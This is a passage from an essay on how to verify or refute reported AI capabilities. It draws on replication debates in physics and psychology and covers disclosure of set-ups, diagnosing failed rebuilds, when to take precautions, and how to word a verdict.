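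Most physicists considered the dispute over by around 1975, but Weber and his supporters never did. Collins attributes this to physicists, starting with Richard Garwin, who published papers interpreting ambiguous results as firmly negative. A physicist who saw nothing could have concluded either that there were no waves to detect or that the detector was inadequate. People trying to reproduce an AI capability face the same temptation to write "the model cannot do this" when their evidence supports only "our set-up did not show it".

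Critics of Collins argue that scientists can judge an experiment without looking at its main result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, Allan Franklin pointed to methods such as checking the instruments and ruling out known sources of error. The known-score check is one such method. Collins replies that these checks can also be disputed. Physicists calibrated their detectors with electrical pulses, and Weber could have defended his result for longer by denying that the pulses were a fair substitute for gravitational waves. Similarly, a reporter can object that a benchmark of short programming tasks is a poor check for a scaffold that must run for ten hours. Collins adds that he never claimed that replication was impossible or that Weber's critics were irrational.

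Franklin's reply is more convincing for AI than for many laboratory experiments, because a reporter can share exact copies of the prompts, code and settings. Those files contain much of the skill, so sharing them removes much of the regress, but it returns when the reporter withholds them.

Later gravitational-wave teams used another safeguard that a verifier can copy. A few people secretly added fake signals to the data to test whether everyone else would find them. In an AI rebuild, a colleague could secretly include a task that the model usually solves. If the team reports a failure on that task, something is wrong with the scaffold, the environment or the grader. Collins observes that even the fake signals did not settle everything, because the teams still had to agree on the assumptions used to interpret them.

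It therefore helps if, before the runs, the reporter and the verifier agree which checks would make the rebuild acceptable. A reporter who raises a new objection afterwards should name a specific difference and predict what will happen when the verifier corrects it. FORRT's handbook warns that people can always blame an unwelcome result on unknown differences, and that the same vague suspicion would cast equal doubt on the original study.

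A specific objection can be useful even if it looks like an excuse. The encyclopedia describes the dispute over the "Mozart effect", a supposed improvement in people's spatial abilities after listening to Mozart. When other teams failed to find the effect, Frances Rauscher, who had first reported it, said that it applied only to one class of spatial task and that they had tested another. The philosopher Uljana Feest argues that such exchanges reveal hidden assumptions, which researchers can then test. Similarly, a reporter who says after a failed rebuild that the ability appears only in large programs has narrowed the claim. The verifier should record this and test the narrower version separately.

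### Direct and conceptual replication

Psychologists have a related debate about whether to copy an experiment as closely as possible (direct replication) or test the same idea with different methods (conceptual replication). Crandall and Sherman (2016) favor conceptual replication and allow the measures, design and participants all to differ from the original. Earp and Trafimow prefer direct replication when the finding itself is in doubt. They cite the argument that a conceptual replication can never really fail, because supporters can always blame the change in method. Only the successes then get published, and without direct replications these are unlikely to change anyone's beliefs about the underlying effect.

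Whether to copy the original set-up closely or vary it depends on how the AI claim is worded. A close copy is the better test of "This agent found this flaw in 8 of 100 runs". A broader claim, such as "Current models can find flaws of this kind", is better tested with several scaffolds and new programs, because an exact copy would show only that one example can be repeated.

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, reject the distinction. They define a replication as a study in which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, so a success should raise confidence in the claim and a failure should lower it. If only a success would affect confidence, the study tests how widely the finding applies. By this definition, a rebuild with an f of 0.3 is barely a replication, since 36 failures would lower belief only from 50% to 42%. The verifier may still want to run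 it, because a success would be informative, but should say in advance that a failure will be only weak evidence against the claim.

Their example of a hidden difference is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which indicated that nerves send signals with chemicals. Later attempts to repeat it failed, including some by Loewi. Researchers eventually realized that he had first used winter frogs, whose hearts respond strongly to the chemical, while the failed attempts had used summer frogs. Because the failures shared this unrecognized cause, multiplying their ratios as if they were independent would have led people to reject a true finding.

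A failed direct replication can weaken a claim without disproving it. The psychologist Simone Schnall argued that such a replication provides little evidence about whether a phenomenon exists, especially if it is the only attempt. In *Replication controversies* (2014), the statistician Andrew Gelman replied that if the replication shows that the method's results vary widely, the original evidence was also weaker than it seemed. Likewise, a single impressive AI transcript is weaker evidence than it seems if the results of faithful re-runs vary widely.

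### Finding out why a rebuild failed

The five most common explanations for a failure predict different results if the verifier changes the right thing.

| Explanation | Run that would test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has changed | Send the endpoint simple requests that the reporter's records show it answering reliably, without a scaffold | It now fails many of them |
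| Safeguards interfered | Run a harmless task that needs the same skill, or run the original task with approved access and fewer filters | The model succeeds where there are no blocks |
| The scaffold is weaker | Run the same model on the same task in the reporter's scaffold, at the reporter's site if necessary | The model succeeds only there |
| The verifier was unlucky | Repeat the runs without changing anything | Successes appear at about the claimed rate |
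| The original result was wrong | Restore the suspected hint, leaked answer or lax grader | Success returns only when it is present |

Two explanations for a failure can apply at once. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* notes that, according to Anthropic, requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. A verifier might then get a fluent answer from Opus 4.8 and record it as an ordinary failure by Fable 5. The model identifier returned with the answer should show the switch.

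The verifier should start with checks that need no new runs, such as reading identifiers and regrading the reporter's output. Testing for bad luck makes sense early if f is high and the first set of runs was small. If f is low, this test should come last, because further failures would hardly change the verdict.

If the model succeeds in the reporter's scaffold but fails in the verifier's rebuild, the rebuild may be deficient, or the reporter's scaffold may contain a hint. To find out which, the verifier can add the reporter's features to the rebuild one at a time until the model succeeds, then judge whether the feature responsible is ordinary engineering or part of the answer.

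### The dispute over undisclosed set-ups

Mossel takes the strictest position on disclosure. He would count a discovery by an AI system as scientifically valid only if four things are public: the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model's architecture and parameters, and the full record of prompts and responses. Without the training data, he argues, nobody can tell whether the model worked out the result or retrieved it from a training text, perhaps one in another language or in different terms.

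Mossel applies this standard to a project in which Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 research problems. He praises the choice of problems and the limited time frame, but objects that outsiders cannot search the training data, see the failed branches and prompts, or learn how much computing was used in total. He also points out that many people worked at once, so an idea from one person or conversation could have reached another and looked like an independent discovery.

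Other researchers accept secrecy when publication would be dangerous, as long as someone independent can check the evidence. Following this principle, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure, and McCaslin and colleagues advise giving sensitive details to a body such as a government AI security institute.

The disagreement arises partly because the claims differ. Mossel writes about scientific reasoning and does not discuss hazards. Whether a model reasoned or remembered is central to a claim that it made a discovery, but it matters much less to a claim that it can carry out an attack, since a remembered attack can do the same damage. A verifier of a dangerous capability can therefore often manage without the training data. Publishing a dangerous model's parameters would also give everyone that capability. Mossel's demand for the full record of prompts and responses is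 harder to dismiss, because without it a verifier cannot rule out human help or a success picked from several attempts.

Checking by a trusted party has a precedent in the history of science. According to the encyclopedia, the vacuum pump Otto von Guericke built in the 1650s was so expensive and complicated that others could hardly have copied it. People accepted his results anyway, probably because large audiences had watched his demonstrations. An AI security institute that watches a private demonstration plays a similar role, though the public sees only the institute's statement.

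The arrangement also depends on developers giving outsiders access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's safety policy at 25% for third-party replication of evaluations. The developer had promised to work with outside testers of its safeguards if it judged this necessary and good testers were available, but had not explicitly committed to having any evaluation replicated. Secrecy with an independent check is a reasonable compromise for hazardous material, but without the check the public has to rely on the reporter's claim alone.

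A reporter who keeps the scaffold secret keeps f low, so a failed rebuild counts for little against the claim. A developer who refuses access to the model can prevent anyone from confirming a claim that would embarrass it. If either side has a safe, confidential channel and refuses to use it without a specific reason, that is modest evidence against its position.

### Acting on an unresolved danger

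A developer or regulator may have to decide whether to take a precaution before anyone can settle the claim. Let q be the probability that the claim is true, C the cost of the precaution, and H the harm it would prevent if the claim is true. The precaution is worth taking on average if qH > C, or equivalently if q > C/H. If the harm would be ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%. In the earlier example, 36 failures at f = 0.6 leave q at 30%, so the precaution is still worthwhile. At f = 0.95, q is 9%, just below the threshold. The harm is usually much harder to estimate than this, so the calculation is most useful for showing how certain someone would need to be that the claim is false before doing nothing.

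"Not reproduced" is therefore a poor reason to remove safeguards if the rebuild may have been unfaithful, and a poor reason to withdraw a useful model from everyone. Small, reversible steps make more sense while q is uncertain. The developer can search its usage records for similar activity, monitor requests related to the claimed ability, or limit the riskiest tools to verified customers. It can also delay a more capable successor until someone has run the deciding test.

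Each temporary measure should have an end date and a specified test whose result would determine whether to lift or extend it. Otherwise an untested rumor could restrict legitimate users indefinitely, and rivals would have a reason to start such rumors. The developer can often run the test fastest because it may still have the exact model. If the reporter does not trust the developer with the prompts, an independent institute can get the prompts from the reporter and access to the model from the developer.

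### Wording the verdict

LeBel, Cheung and colleagues, in *A Brief Guide to Evaluate Replications*, list six features that readers need in order to judge a replication: how similar the method was, what differed, how independent the investigators were, how open the methods and data are, whether the analysis itself can be reproduced, and what evidence supports the background assumptions. For an AI capability, a verdict report should include at least:

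- the exact claim and success rule, and the date of the written plan
- the number of successes, partial successes, failures, blocked runs and void runs
- the model identifiers, the dates of the runs and the results of any checks for silent changes
- every known difference from the original, and every part of the original that remains unknown
- the value of f chosen beforehand, the reasons for it, and the verdict at higher and lower values
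- who did the work, what they stand to gain, and what help the reporter gave
- which materials outsiders can see, and who holds the rest
- the result or document that would most change the verdict

The summary should be no firmer than the evidence. "Refuted" suits a claim that gave a success rate and conditions, once a faithful re-run has failed enough times. "Unsupported" is better when the reporter's evidence turns out to be invalid, for example because the grader accepted empty answers, since the model might still have the ability. For the rebuild with an f of 0.6, a fair summary would be: "The model did not find the flaw in 36 runs. The team rebuilt the scaffold from an outline and estimated a 60% chance that it was close enough to the original. The failures lower the probability of the claim from 50% to about 30%. The original system prompt would allow a stronger test."

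FORRT's handbook recommends descriptive, impersonal language, because a failed replication can damage the original researchers' reputation. It also suggests inviting them to comment and publishing their response with the report. If they disagree, they can use the response to identify the difference that matters and supply the missing file.
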